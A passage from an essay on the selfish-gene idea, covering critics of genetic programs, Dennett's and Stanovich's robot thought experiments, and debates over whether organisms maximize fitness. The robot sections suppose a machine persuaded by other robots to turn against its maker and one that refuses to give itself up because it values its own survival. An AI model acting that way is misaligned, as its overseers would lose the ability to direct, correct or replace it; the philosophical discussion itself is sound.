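The lack of foresight matters most for the reward lists. A gene spreads only because of effects it has already had in bodies, so selection cannot prepare for anything new. A clever designer might have guessed that people would one day make a sweet substance with no food value, and built in a precaution.

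On the other hand, selection has a way of correcting mistakes that the Andromedans lack. Suppose that a variant that limits the appetite for sugar makes up 1 per cent of the copies at its place in a population's genomes, and that it multiplies 10 per cent faster than its rival in every generation, which would be a very large advantage. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. To reach 99 to 1, it has to grow 99 × 99 = 9,801 times larger. The number of generations this takes is

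**ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96**

or about 2,400 years if a generation lasts 25. If sugar has been cheap for two centuries, or eight generations, the variant would so far have gone from 1 per cent to about 2. Selection can therefore correct a reward list if conditions stay the same for long enough, but people can change their diet much faster than that.

Dawkins himself pointed out another difference, that the genes are both the Andromedans who sent the instructions and the instructions themselves. The Andromedans in the novel have intentions, so one could compare what the computer does with what they meant it to do, but genes have no intentions. Saying that a sweet tooth was "for" finding nourishing food means only that it spread in the past because it led people to such food.

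### Whether the genome is a program

Other critics reject the idea that an animal's genes contain a program for it. The American psychologist Susan Oyama argued in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) that this idea repeats the mistake of some early biologists, who believed that the egg or sperm held a tiny, fully formed animal. In her view, both ideas assume that the animal's design exists before development begins. Oyama held that the design arises during development, as genes, the rest of the cell and the surroundings act on one another, and that biologists have no good reason to credit it to the genes alone.

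Experiments by the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb illustrate her point. Newly hatched mallard ducklings prefer a mallard mother's call to a hen's, even if they have never heard either. Gottlieb found that this preference, which might seem to be programmed by genes, depends partly on hearing duckling sounds before hatching, as nearly every duckling in nature does. When he silenced embryos in the egg and kept them away from other ducklings, they did not prefer the mallard call after hatching.

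The British physiologist Denis Noble has made a similar case for many years. In *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed*, Noble, Noble and Bourret argue that genes are tools of the living system, not its controllers. They blame Dawkins for teaching the opposite, and take the lack of sweeping genetic cures for cancer and schizophrenia as evidence that he was wrong. This is weak evidence, because cures would also be hard to find if many genes each had a small effect, which Dawkins's theory allows. Denis Noble's work on the heart is more persuasive. No gene contains the rhythm of the heartbeat. Genes supply proteins in a cell's outer membrane that let electrically charged atoms through. This changes the voltage, which then opens or closes the proteins, and the rhythm comes from this repeating cycle.

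The biologist Brian Goodwin thought that development depends mostly on physics. Dawkins illustrated this view with a whirlpool. The laws of physics produce the spiral, and a gene could only switch it from clockwise to anticlockwise. Dawkins replied that Goodwin might be right and that they differed only in degree. He expected that selection could easily make a rhino's horn longer, blunter or thinner, but he accepted that development might seriously limit which shapes are possible. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) he had compared the genome to a recipe, because no single word of a recipe corresponds to a particular crumb of the cake. He wasn't consistent, since in 1996 he again said that an animal carries its own "blueprint".

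None of these critics claims that genes can steer an animal from moment to moment, so their objections do not affect the time-lag argument. The objections do count against Dawkins's further statement that genes have "ultimate power" over behaviour because they dictate how the nervous system develops. If a duckling's preferences come from both its genes and the sounds it hears in the egg, it is misleading to call those preferences the genes' policy. Selection could still have favoured the genes involved, because nearly all ducklings hear those sounds.

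### Determinism and passive organisms

The preface of *The Selfish Gene* describes people as robots "blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". At a thirtieth-anniversary event in 2006, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said this sentence had struck him when he first read the book. Other readers have been less sympathetic. Nautilus' *The Case Against the Selfish Gene* (2023) objects to treating the organism as a mere vehicle, and the journalist Andrew Brown complained in the Church Times in June 2026 that Dawkins had denied all agency to the agents that actually do the selecting.

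The argument continued at the book's fiftieth anniversary. Hooper (2026), in *Cinquant'anni di egoismo*, judged the central thesis still valid after half a century of genetics. The historian Nathaniel Comfort was troubled by the book's determinism and the passivity of its organisms. He took these to imply that traits such as aggression are hard-wired. Coyne (2026), an evolutionary biologist, answered in *Nathaniel Comfort's misguided take on The Selfish Gene at 50* that organisms really are passive, because whatever they do to affect the spread of genes is a product of genes. Coyne added that selfish genes need not produce selfish or aggressive individuals.

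Both of them describe chapter 4 poorly. In that chapter, the genes are passive and the animal makes the decisions. Coyne is right that the animal's abilities have an evolutionary history, but that history doesn't determine each decision, any more than Deep Blue's programmers determined each of its moves when they wrote the program.

Dawkins thought the word "robot" had caused some of the trouble. In a note to the 1989 edition, he wrote that people associate it with rigid, stupid machines, although robots can learn and be creative. He denied that a robot is any more "deterministic" than a person. Whether human decisions have earlier causes is an old question about free will. Genes make little difference to it, because a decision caused entirely by upbringing would raise the same difficulty.

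### Personification and "born selfish"

In an introduction for the 2006 edition, Dawkins again defended personifying genes and gave examples of other scientists who had found such devices useful. The biologist Jacques Monod said that he worked on chemical problems by asking what he would do if he were an electron. The chemist Peter Atkins compared a ray of light that bends as it enters water to a lifeguard on his way to a drowning swimmer. The lifeguard runs some way along the beach before swimming because he runs faster than he swims, and the light similarly follows the quickest path. Hamilton, in a 1972 paper, had asked readers to credit genes "temporarily" with intelligence and some freedom of choice.

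According to Dawkins, the device also helps biologists avoid errors when they work out whether selection would favour some kind of altruism. This defence is fair if they can translate the result back into a statement about numbers of copies. That is easy for "a gene wants its bearer to help her sister" but harder for "she disobeyed her genes", because nothing in a statement about numbers of copies corresponds to an order.

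Dawkins did withdraw one statement from the first chapter: "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." In 2006 he still recommended the teaching, but he called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence and others like it. He explained that he had not begun to think clearly about the difference between replicators and vehicles until 1978. In 1976 he had sometimes moved from the selfishness of genes, a metaphor about copying, to selfishness as a character trait in people.

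The deleted sentence justified resisting one's genes on the simple ground that they make people selfish. Without it, the book's closing call to rebel needs another justification. By Hamilton's rule, a gene can spread because it makes its bearer generous to her siblings. Selection may therefore have already made people kinder, at least within families, and the difficulty for someone who wants more kindness may be extending it to strangers.

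## Thought experiments about machines built to serve someone else

Dawkins used the Andromedans to explain how a maker can direct a machine it cannot supervise. Dennett asked whether such a machine could have thoughts and purposes of its own. He told a story about one in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), an essay first published in one of his books in 1987, and retold it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The psychologist Keith Stanovich later turned the story into an argument for rebelling against one's genes, though that was not Dennett's purpose.

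### The sleeper and the robot

Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way to live that long is to lie in a chamber cooled almost to absolute zero, which will wake you in 2401. The chamber needs power and protection for more than four hundred years. You can't rely on your grandchildren, who will be long dead, or on later descendants, who may take no interest in you. You could install the chamber at a site with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. A more expensive solution is to put it inside a giant robot that can avoid danger and look for energy and spare parts. Dennett compares the fixed chamber to a plant and the robot to an animal, and supposes that you choose the robot.

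You will be unconscious throughout, so you have to arrange beforehand that the robot tends to do whatever is most likely to serve you. Like the Andromedans, you can't predict its circumstances in detail, so the robot has to set subsidiary goals for itself, based on its own condition and its ultimate goal of getting you to 2401. If fuel is running out where it is, for example, it may decide to move to another continent and spend years preparing for the journey. Dennett doesn't assume that the robot is conscious or has free will. When he says that it "chooses", he means only that its program branches depending on the data it has.

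He then makes the task harder by adding other robots. Many people want to sleep until 2401, when travellers from another galaxy are due to arrive, and their robots compete with yours for energy and safety. Some may be cheaply built parasites that wait to exploit a more expensive robot. Your robot has to judge when to cooperate and when to form an alliance. It has little time and no reliable way to tell honest partners from cheats, so it must take risks, as a chess player does.

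A robot with this much discretion can go wrong even while it is trying to protect you, because some of its projects may last a century and turn out to be bad ideas. It can also stop trying to protect you if another robot persuades it to put some other cause above its mission, and it may then act against you or even destroy itself. Dennett points out that all its preferences will still descend from the ones you gave it, but this doesn't guarantee that acting on them will be good for you.

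### Borrowed meaning

Dennett told this story as part of an argument about meaning. Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for "aboutness", as Dennett and Haugeland call it in *Intentionality* (1987). It is the property that a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it that way, so philosophers call its intentionality *derived*. The American philosopher John Searle argued that computers have only this derived kind, which they get from the people who program them, while human thoughts have meaning in their own right.

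The 1988 essay illustrates derived meaning with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If its coin detector accepts a metal slug, that is a mistake. If somebody moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight, the detector accepts quarter-balboas, and accepting an American quarter is now the mistake. The mechanism is unchanged, but the meaning of its internal state depends on what the owners use the machine for.

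Dennett uses the robot to apply the same reasoning to people. If a manufactured thing can only have derived intentionality, then all the robot's thoughts get their meaning from the sleeper, even after the robot has spent centuries on projects that harm the sleeper. Dennett calls this position "client centrism". But humans are also survival machines, which natural selection shaped to preserve genes, so anyone who insists on client centrism for the robot should accept that human thoughts get their meaning from genes. Anyone who finds that absurd can instead accept that the robot's thoughts can have meaning in the same way human thoughts do.

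Dennett accepts that human meaning originally came from genes but holds that it is still real, because people have built on it through experience and culture. The American philosopher Fred Dretske suggested to him that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it at the moment of its creation. Dennett replied that the change is gradual and has no sharp threshold, just as no one can identify the first member of a species. He thought the ability to respond flexibly to whatever comes next mattered more than any particular history, though he granted that recent behaviour is good evidence of that ability.

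This argument tests consistency, which thought experiments can do well. It does not show that people act against their genes, since a robot with purely borrowed meanings could still run off with the capsule, and one with meanings of its own could guard the sleeper until 2401. The story does undermine one quick objection to the idea of rebellion, that a thing made for somebody else's purpose can't have any other purpose.

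### Objections to derived meaning

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett complained that philosophers had dismissed or ignored his suggestion that people are survival machines. He replied that biologists agree that human bodies are products of a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes in the first instance, and disagree only about how important this is. His reply supports one premise of the argument, but a philosopher can accept that premise and still deny that a history of selection settles what a thought is about.

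Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, also questions the biology. If selection designed human minds, it should at least help to explain why people have them, but some philosophers of biology deny that it does. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection eliminates traits but doesn't create them. Suppose an animal has a daughter with a useful new mutation and a son without it. The son dies young, and the daughter passes the mutation to her own daughter. The granddaughter has the trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it. Her uncle's death made no difference to whether she has it.

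The philosopher Karen Neander, on the other side of this dispute, answered that selection can help to explain traits that build up over many steps. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, and the second occurs once in a million births. If only ten animals born in each generation carry the first mutation, it will take about 100,000 generations on average for one to be born with both. If selection has spread the first mutation to a million animals born in each generation, the average wait is about one generation. The early deaths of animals without the first mutation therefore help to explain why any animal has both. Nanay regards the matter as very controversial, but Neander's answer seems good enough for Dennett, who needs to explain only why humans in general have minds, not why particular individuals do.

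A more serious difficulty is that genes do not mean anything. A shopping list gets its meaning from the shopper's thoughts, and the robot's states could get theirs from the sleeper's, but it is hard to see how human thoughts could get their meaning from genes. Dennett called genes the "Unmeant Meaners". This fits his view that a thing has thoughts about the world if treating it as having them is the best way to explain its behaviour, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has them. People who accept that standard will probably accept the comparison between humans and robots, but Searle's followers won't, because they think there is a deeper fact.

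Dennett's standard is also awkward for the idea of defying one's genes. He held that when two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, no fact makes one of them right. One can say that a taste for sweetness is for finding sugar, in which case saccharin triggers it by mistake, or that it is for finding sweet things, in which case saccharin satisfies it. If neither account is the right one, there may be no fact about whether a person who drinks saccharin in her tea has departed from the purpose of her taste for sweetness. Biologists can still find out whether drinking it affects how many descendants she has.

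### A spacecraft that controls itself

Dennett used an example from real engineering in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, and returned to it in 1995. When the Viking spacecraft was too far from Earth for engineers in Houston to control it, they sent it a program that put it in control of itself. It still pursued the goals they had given it, but it alone decided how to reach them. Dennett says this made it autonomous, since autonomy is only "a fancy term for 'self-control.'"

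NASA in fact ran the Viking missions from Pasadena, but the first lander had to control its own descent to Mars in July 1976. A radio signal took about 19 minutes to reach Earth, so the descent was over long before anyone could have responded.

Dennett then imagines that a craft like this lands on a planet of little green men, who alter its software and use it as a recreational vehicle or a nursery for their young. The craft has lost its autonomy to new controllers. He meant this as a warning that a person who escapes the control of genes might only come under the control of *memes*, Dawkins's word for units of culture that spread by imitation. In his lecture *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), Dennett still insisted that causation is different from control. Houston's engineers caused the spacecraft to have its goals, but after the handover they no longer controlled what it did.

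Until the green men arrive, though, the spacecraft is like an animal following Dawkins's single instruction, because it can choose its methods but not its goals.

### Short and long leashes

In *The Robot's Rebellion*, Stanovich (2004) adopted Dawkins's terms "vehicle" and "survival machine". He conceded that "interactor", the philosopher David Hull's preferred term, described active organisms better, but he kept "vehicle" and "robot" because he wanted to disturb readers enough to change how they think. He claimed that people can be vehicles for their genes without having to go on serving them.

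Stanovich used the image of a leash to describe how closely genes control behaviour. Blackmore's review of his book, also titled *The Robot's Rebellion*, traces the image to Edward O. Wilson's claim that genes will always keep culture on a leash. On a short leash, genes specify the response to each situation, as they may for a bacterium. Stanovich compared this to a driver steering her car from inside. On a long leash, genes provide general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them, as NASA's engineers had to do for a Mars explorer.

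Dennett describes a similar contrast in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. A weaverbird seems to build its nest with a set of specialised routines, each with only the information it needs, like a spy who knows only his own part of an operation. This works while conditions are predictable, but unpredictable conditions call for something more like a commando raid, in which everyone knows the whole plan and can improvise if something goes wrong. A child who copied the nest blade by blade might produce an identical one by a very different process.

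Stanovich's leash differs from both comparisons because a single human brain contains both a short leash and a long one. He called the brain's automatic processes *TASS*, "the autonomous set of systems". They include recognising faces, understanding speech and keeping one's balance, and they run whenever something triggers them. He contrasted them with an analytic system that is slow and limited but can reason about hypothetical situations. Prospect's *What drives the human*, a review of the book, gives the example of a diner who avoids a dish because he disliked it on an earlier visit. If he learns that the restaurant has a new chef, he can work out that the dish may now be better and order it. Stanovich based his claim that people sometimes override automatic responses in this way on laboratory experiments.

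Stanovich and West (2004), in *The rationality debate as a progressive research program*, say that they did not mean to call either the automatic or the analytic system rational or irrational, because one can judge whether behaviour is rational only from the whole organism's point of view. Automatic processes can serve the person, as when an automatic response pulls a child back from a cliff, and reasoning can serve the genes very well, for instance when a man plans for years how to find a wife and support a large family.

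A long leash is also different from a conflict of interests. Stanovich complained that Wilson's followers, the sociobiologists, treated the leash as short and so overlooked the possibility that the interests of vehicles and genes might conflict. In Blackmore's paraphrase, the vehicle is sometimes "more like a Mars explorer run amok". But a rover beyond its engineers' reach runs amok only if it also has a goal that differs from theirs, and a long leash doesn't give it one.

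Humans may have had such goals from the start. Dennett's robot begins with an explicit instruction to keep the sleeper safe, and must lose sight of that instruction before it can betray him. People start with something more like Dawkins's list of rewards, which doesn't mention genes. In Dennett's terms, they have a commando's freedom to improvise but were never told the plan. They can therefore act against their genes' interests without any corruption of their original goals.

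### The larger container

Stanovich retold the capsule story with a new ending. The robot has guarded the sleeper for 300 of the planned 400 years, but it is wearing out and will not last the final century. It then meets a huge container, built later, that protects many capsules at once more efficiently than a robot can protect one. The container offers to take the capsule for the last hundred years if it can use up the robot's remaining energy and materials.

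Dennett's 1995 version contains no such offer, so Stanovich appears to have added it. *Prospect*'s retelling says only that the robot may at some point need to transfer the sleeper to a new, better-designed robot.

When Dennett's robot goes astray, it may well destroy itself, and the sleeper would be better off if the robot had stayed loyal. With the addition, loyalty destroys the robot. The sleeper would accept the offer without hesitation, since the robot exists only to protect the capsule. But the robot has been active for three centuries while the sleeper lay inert, and it may see no reason to give up its remaining years for him.

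Some animals do sacrifice themselves to pass on their genes. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. As far as anyone knows, salmon can't consider whether to refuse this sacrifice, but Stanovich argues that humans can.

### Whose goals does an action serve?

Stanovich sorted goals by whether they serve the genes alone, the person alone, or both. *Prospect* describes his two standards as "evolutionary rationality", which means acting to serve the genes' interests, and "instrumental rationality", which means acting to fulfil the goals of the vehicle (the person).

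The two standards agree about most ordinary behaviour. Someone who jerks her hand away from a hot pan avoids pain and injury, and keeps a hand she may need to feed her children.

*Prospect* illustrates a goal that serves only genes with a man who starts an affair with an attractive student without thinking about the consequences. If she becomes pregnant, he may have an extra child who carries his genes, while he loses his job and his marriage. At the other extreme, a retired woman learns the cello. She enjoys it, but it will probably make no difference to the number of her descendants.

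Playing the cello and having sex with contraception both serve only the person, who is the genes' "vehicle." Only sex with contraception could be an act of rebellion, because it usually reduces the number of copies the genes leave. A count of how often people act against their genes should therefore leave out activities that merely fail to help the genes, such as cello lessons.

The craving for fat and sugar is harder to classify. *Prospect* treats it as a goal of the genes. Where food is cheap, the craving may no longer help either genes or people, though it often does genes little harm because much of the illness it causes comes after people have had their children. It belongs with the goals that serve only genes if we classify it by how it spread, but it may belong in a fourth group, of goals that serve neither, if we count the copies it produces now. Memes can produce such goals too.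 Blackmore mentions martyrdom, and a young man who dies for a cause before having children has lost his life and left no descendants, although his relatives might benefit.

A further problem is that the man wanted the affair, so in a sense it fulfilled one of his goals. To say that it served only his genes, one has to hold that his job and marriage matter more to him than the desire he acted on. Stanovich therefore needed an account of how people rank their own desires, which he offered later in the book. Without one, anything people do willingly could be said to serve the vehicle, and no willing act would serve the genes alone.

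### Why the robot would mind

The container story works only if the robot has something to lose. Dennett did not assume this, because his argument about meaning needs only a robot that plans and responds flexibly. If the robot in Stanovich's version has no experiences and cares only about the sleeper, it should accept the offer. It protected itself for three centuries to keep the capsule safe, and that reason no longer applies.

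A refusal makes sense if the robot has self-preservation as a goal in its own right, and the designer might well have built it that way. For 300 years, "avoid being destroyed" and "keep the sleeper safe" would lead to nearly the same actions, and the shorter rule is easier to apply in an emergency. A designer trying to save effort could install that rule without ever thinking about containers. Selection may similarly have given animals a fear of death that persists even when their death would help their relatives. The refusal is therefore plausible, but it still depends on an assumption about how the designer built the robot.

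Readers may also be attributing their own feelings to the robot. They first imagine being the sleeper, and then learn that they are the robot. They know they would mind being broken up for parts, so the robot's reluctance seems natural. Their reaction would then be evidence only that people have experiences and preferences, which we already knew.

Blackmore accepts Stanovich's description of genes, memes and vehicles but asks why anyone should side with the vehicle. Stanovich denies that there is an inner self who owns the body and gives it orders. Without such a self, she argues, one might rationally put the whole ecosystem first, or great works of science and literature, or even the survival of human genes. The container story can't settle this, because it shows at most that the robot's interests differ from the sleeper's, and a robot might recognise the difference and still choose to help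 the sleeper.

### How often goals diverge

The capsule stories can't show how often robots, or people, would come to act against whatever made them, because the author decides what happens. An author can surround the robot with persuasive strangers, as Dennett did, or make a container appear just as the robot is wearing out. An author could as easily describe a robot that meets nobody, keeps to its task and opens the capsule on time in 2401.

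In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview about twenty years after the book, Stanovich still defends his analysis of the conflict between people's goals and those of genes and memes, but he does not think the conflict is constant. He says that, counting individual responses, the vast majority of what the automatic systems produce is highly rational. He attributes the contrary impression partly to experiments that psychologists deliberately filled with problems in which the automatic answer is wrong.

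Measuring the conflict by counting responses can misrepresent the stakes. A person eats about a thousand meals a year, and most of them are good for the person and, if anything, for the genes. A couple might each eat 20,000 such meals over twenty years and decide once, at the beginning, to have no children. Almost all of their actions would count as suiting their genes, but they leave no descendants.

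## Evolutionary theory on whether organisms aim at reproduction

Unlike a writer of capsule stories, an evolutionary theorist can propose only minds that selection could have produced. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers who all accepted Hamilton's rule disagreed sharply about whether selection could produce an animal that aims to spread its genes, and they argued mostly about humans.

### People as fitness-maximizers

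The zoologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologists William Irons and Paul Turke expected people in very different societies to behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. Irons proposed in 1979 that evolved tendencies lead people to do whatever maximizes that fitness in their own environment. He had found that among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran, richer men had more children than poorer ones, so pursuing the wealth their neighbours admired also helped men spread their genes.

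These researchers did not think that people consciously count their descendants. Some held that people serve their genes better if they don't know they are doing it. Alexander wrote that culture obviously does not track the genes' interests precisely, but that historically it has done so "much more closely than we might have imagined". Others made stronger claims. The biologist Austin Hughes thought that people can read their social surroundings and work out, with reasonable certainty, which behaviour will maximize their inclusive fitness. Robin Dunbar suggested that a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity, might underlie all the social arrangements within a species.

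They usually tested such ideas by checking whether people who followed a custom left more descendants. Crook and Crook, for example, studied Tibetan families in which one woman marries several men. They compared these families' reproduction with that of other Tibetans and concluded that the custom promoted fitness in certain conditions.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that the conditions in question included farming estates, landlords, monasteries and taxes, none of which had existed long enough to shape the human mind. He added that if the figures had shown the opposite, the Crooks would hardly have concluded that people lack a disposition to learn useful behaviour. He thought the school's central claim was nearly empty, because something in people's heads must produce any behaviour that spreads their genes, and the claim doesn't identify what.

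Symons also thought counting offspring was a poor way to find out what a trait is for. Fever may help a mammal fight infection, but the animals with the highest fevers may leave fewer young than animals that never fell ill.

### Adaptation-executers

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave the opposing view its best-known wording in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), where they wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Eliezer Yudkowsky later brought the phrase into writing about AI. Tooby and Cosmides illustrated the difference with a woman called Susan, who salts her eggs. A researcher who sees Susan as a fitness-maximizer would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that mechanism met the body's needs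 when salt was harder to find.

They set out the reasoning at greater length in Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*. It has five premises:

1. A gene becomes common because of effects it had in earlier bodies.
2. An animal receives its genes at conception, before it meets the situations in which it will have to act, so selection cannot fit its behaviour to those particular situations.
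3. The effect of an act on fitness lies in the future, often generations away, so the animal cannot perceive it when it acts.
4. An animal can respond only to what it can detect, so selection favours mechanisms that respond to cues that used to go along with fitness.
5. A cue that goes along with fitness in one environment may not do so in another.

An animal's behaviour therefore spreads its genes only to the extent that its surroundings resemble those of its ancestors in the relevant ways.

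Tooby and Cosmides illustrated the fifth premise with incest avoidance. People seem to lose sexual interest in those they grew up with. For most of the human past, a child's constant companions were often brothers and sisters, so this response prevented inbreeding. Unrelated children raised together in communal nurseries on Israeli kibbutzim reportedly also avoided one another as partners, although they would have been genetically suitable. Later interviews by Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai cast doubt on this evidence, since many people raised this way remembered being attracted to their companions. The example still shows how a shared childhood can be a sign of kinship in one setting but not in another.

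The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of nearly all animals but less clearly true of people, who can predict quite well that sex without contraception may lead to a child. Tooby and Cosmides answered that prediction isn't enough, because a planner also needs goals and a way to recognise when she has reached them. A woman may know how to have ten children, for example, but not want to. Tooby and Cosmides thought selection had supplied goals such as staying warm or protecting one's infant.

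They also concluded, more boldly, that no mechanism could maximize fitness in every environment, even in principle. Across all possible environments, any cue could go with any outcome, so no cue would carry information. Symons compared a mind whose only rule was "maximize fitness" to a chess program whose only rule was "win".

This rules out a perfect maximizer, but no species has had to cope with all possible environments. Turke claimed only that human consciousness, by which he meant the ability to imagine and compare possible actions, was general enough to keep behaviour close to the maximum. A chess program can aim to win even if it judges positions by other rules. In the same way, a person could decide to have as many descendants as possible and use everything she knows to do so. The five premises give good reason to think that selection is unlikely to have installed such an aim, but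 they don't show that nobody could adopt it.

### A taste for sweetness in two environments

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how an unchanged rule can go from helping to harming. Suppose that every meal offers two foods. Choosing the more nourishing one raises an animal's expected number of surviving young by one tiny unit, and choosing the other lowers it by one. An animal that chooses at random gains nothing on average. If the sweeter food is the more nourishing one in a fraction *p* of meals, an animal that always eats the sweeter food gains, per meal,

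**p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1**

In a forest where sweetness usually means ripe fruit, *p* might be 0.9. An animal following the rule then gains an average of 0.8 units per meal, or 80 units in 100 meals. In a town full of sweets and drinks sweetened with saccharin, *p* might be 0.4, and the animal loses an average of 20 units in 100 meals, which is worse than it would do by choosing at random.

Selection could favour the rule in the forest even if sweetness was an imperfect guide. Any *p* above 0.5 would have been enough, if we ignore the fitness disadvantage of having taste buds. An animal in the town cannot taste that *p* has fallen.

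Suppose that a townswoman also notices which foods keep her going until evening, and so learns to choose correctly in 70 per cent of meals. She gains 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 of a unit per meal, compared with a full unit for a perfect chooser. Learning has restored much of what she lost when the environment changed. Members of the fitness-maximizing school had roughly this in mind when they emphasised flexibility. But she is still following a cue, the feeling of lasting energy, which could mislead her as sweetness did if food became so plentiful that the most filling meals made people ill.

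Besides saccharine, Tooby and Cosmides's examples of manufactured cues include erotic magazines and films that supply gossip about people the viewer will never meet. Symons described tobacco and cannabis use among the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had reported that about half the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, all for a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to marry.

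Symons expected his opponents to look for a hidden way that smoking helped the Efe reproduce. He saw no reason to expect one, and thought it more useful to find out how the drugs act on the brain. Bailey's figures make a hidden benefit look unlikely, though they don't show directly that smokers had fewer children.

### The sperm-bank argument

Sperm banks have to pay men to donate, even though a donor gives up only a few hours and may have dozens of children whom other people raise. If people aimed at spreading their genes, men would compete fiercely to donate.

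Writers usually credit this argument to Symons. *Sage of Sex and Psyche*, Pinker's 2025 obituary of him, observes that contraception does not put people off sex and that sperm banks "are not plagued by reverse embezzlement", meaning staff secretly adding their own sperm. The sperm bank example does not appear in Symons's 1990 paper. But *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1989) refers to an undated text in which he discussed how unrecognisable a world of true fitness-maximizers would be. That text was probably a draft of his chapter on the misuse of Darwinism in *The Adapted Mind* (1992), and the chapter is the most likely source of the example.

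Reverse embezzlement occasionally happens. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm to inseminate patients in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have since identified more than 90 of his children. He may have wanted descendants or just found it convenient. Such doctors are rare enough to make headlines, but if people aimed to maximize their reproductive fitness, every clinic would have to guard against them.

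The sperm bank argument does not count against the idea that people's behaviour suited their genes in the past, when there were no sperm banks. It is a much bigger problem for Hughes and Turke, who credited people with a general ability to find out what would spread their genes. Men know what a sperm bank does with a donation, yet most have never considered making one. Symons made a similar point about family size. People in industrial societies know similar couples who have many children, but few choose to copy them, as birth records confirm.

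### How behaviour works and what it achieves

Tooby and Cosmides accepted population growth as evidence that humans had on average behaved "overwhelmingly 'adaptively'" since the beginning of farming. The population had grown from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years. But they attributed most or all of this growth to better food production and medicine, and these gains could have hidden failures in many other kinds of behaviour.

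They may have conceded too much. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations of 25 years, so the growth per generation was

**1,000^(1/400) ≈ 1.017**

On average, then, each couple had only about 2.03 children who survived to replace them. The total is enormous because the growth continued for so long. The figure is no sign that couples were maximizing reproduction, though it doesn't rule that out, since early death and scarcity may explain why most did no better.

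A better reply is that a description of how behaviour works and a description of what it achieves can both be true. In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov calculated that an animal should leave a patch of food when the rate at which it finds food there drops to the average for its surroundings, including travel time. Many animals do roughly this, and a biologist can predict their movements without knowing how they do it. Dunbar defended his field on similar grounds, saying that sociobiologists study the genetic consequences of behaviour and need not assume anything about how genes control it.

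Tooby and Cosmides agreed that such patterns are worth finding but wanted to know what produces them. Charnov's result led other biologists to look for further mechanisms by asking how an animal could estimate the average for its surroundings. The same bird can be accurately described as a maximizer and as an animal that responds to particular cues. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when conditions change in a way that the bird's mechanisms cannot register. A biologist who treats the bird as a maximizer will then expect it to adjust, while one who knows which cues it uses will expect it to go wrong. Contraception and saccharin are changes of this kind, so the choice of description affects what a biologist would predict about people who use them.

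It also matters for what rebellion could mean. Turke had described people in new surroundings as possibly "off track", and Symons thought even this was misleading. A hand with six fingers departs from the usual human design, but no part of that design aims at maximum fitness, and selection is not a designer who wanted it, so people have no track to leave. If Symons is right, a woman who decides against children has not abandoned a goal that she or anyone else had for her. "Rebelling" against her genes can then mean only that she acts against the effects for which selection favoured her desires.

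### Genes that disagree

Cosmides and Tooby (1981) had already explained in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict* why a person's genes do not always gain from the same behaviour, but both sides usually wrote as if they did. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have a few genes of their own, and in most species only mothers pass them on. Pollen therefore does not help spread a plant's mitochondrial genes. In many species that normally produce both pollen and seeds, some mitochondrial variants stop the plant making pollen, and genes in the cell's nucleus have evolved that restore it.

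*Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such an element as a stretch of DNA that can increase its own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers. One kind, the segregation distorter, gets into more than half of a carrier's sperm or eggs. The best-studied example in house mice is the *t-haplotype*, a long section of one chromosome that a mouse usually inherits as a unit. Some of its genes make a male's sperm swim badly, and another protects the sperm that carry the t-haplotype. A male with one copy can pass it to 90 per cent or more of his young. Males with two copies are sterile, and many versions kill any embryo that inherits two copies.

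Suppose, again with invented figures, that a normal male fathers ten pups and a male with one copy of the t-haplotype fathers eight. The t-haplotype reaches 90 per cent of the eight, or 7.2 pups. An ordinary gene in a normal male would reach only five, so the t-haplotype spreads while it is rare, even though its carrier fathers two fewer pups. A gene on another chromosome of the same male reaches half of the eight, or four instead of five. Nearly all the mouse's other genes therefore reach fewer pups, and a variant among them that restored normal sperm would tend to spread.

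In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared this situation to a "parliament of genes", in which each member pursues its own interest but the others combine to suppress any member that harms the rest. Genes can't literally form a coalition, but Leigh argued that selection favours a suppressor at any of thousands of places in the genome, while the distorter can gain only at its own.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, used mathematical models to find when the majority would prevail. They found that the more a selfish element affects the individual, the more likely the rest of the genome is to suppress it, and the faster the suppression spreads. The mouse example shows why. Suppose that a suppressor gives a carrier of the t-haplotype normal sperm but leaves him with half a pup fewer, and does no harm in other mice. It then reaches half of 9.5 pups,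 or 4.75, compared with four without suppression, so it spreads. If the t-haplotype left the male with only a fifth of a pup fewer, an unlinked gene would reach 4.9 pups without suppression, which is more than 4.75, so the suppressor would not spread.

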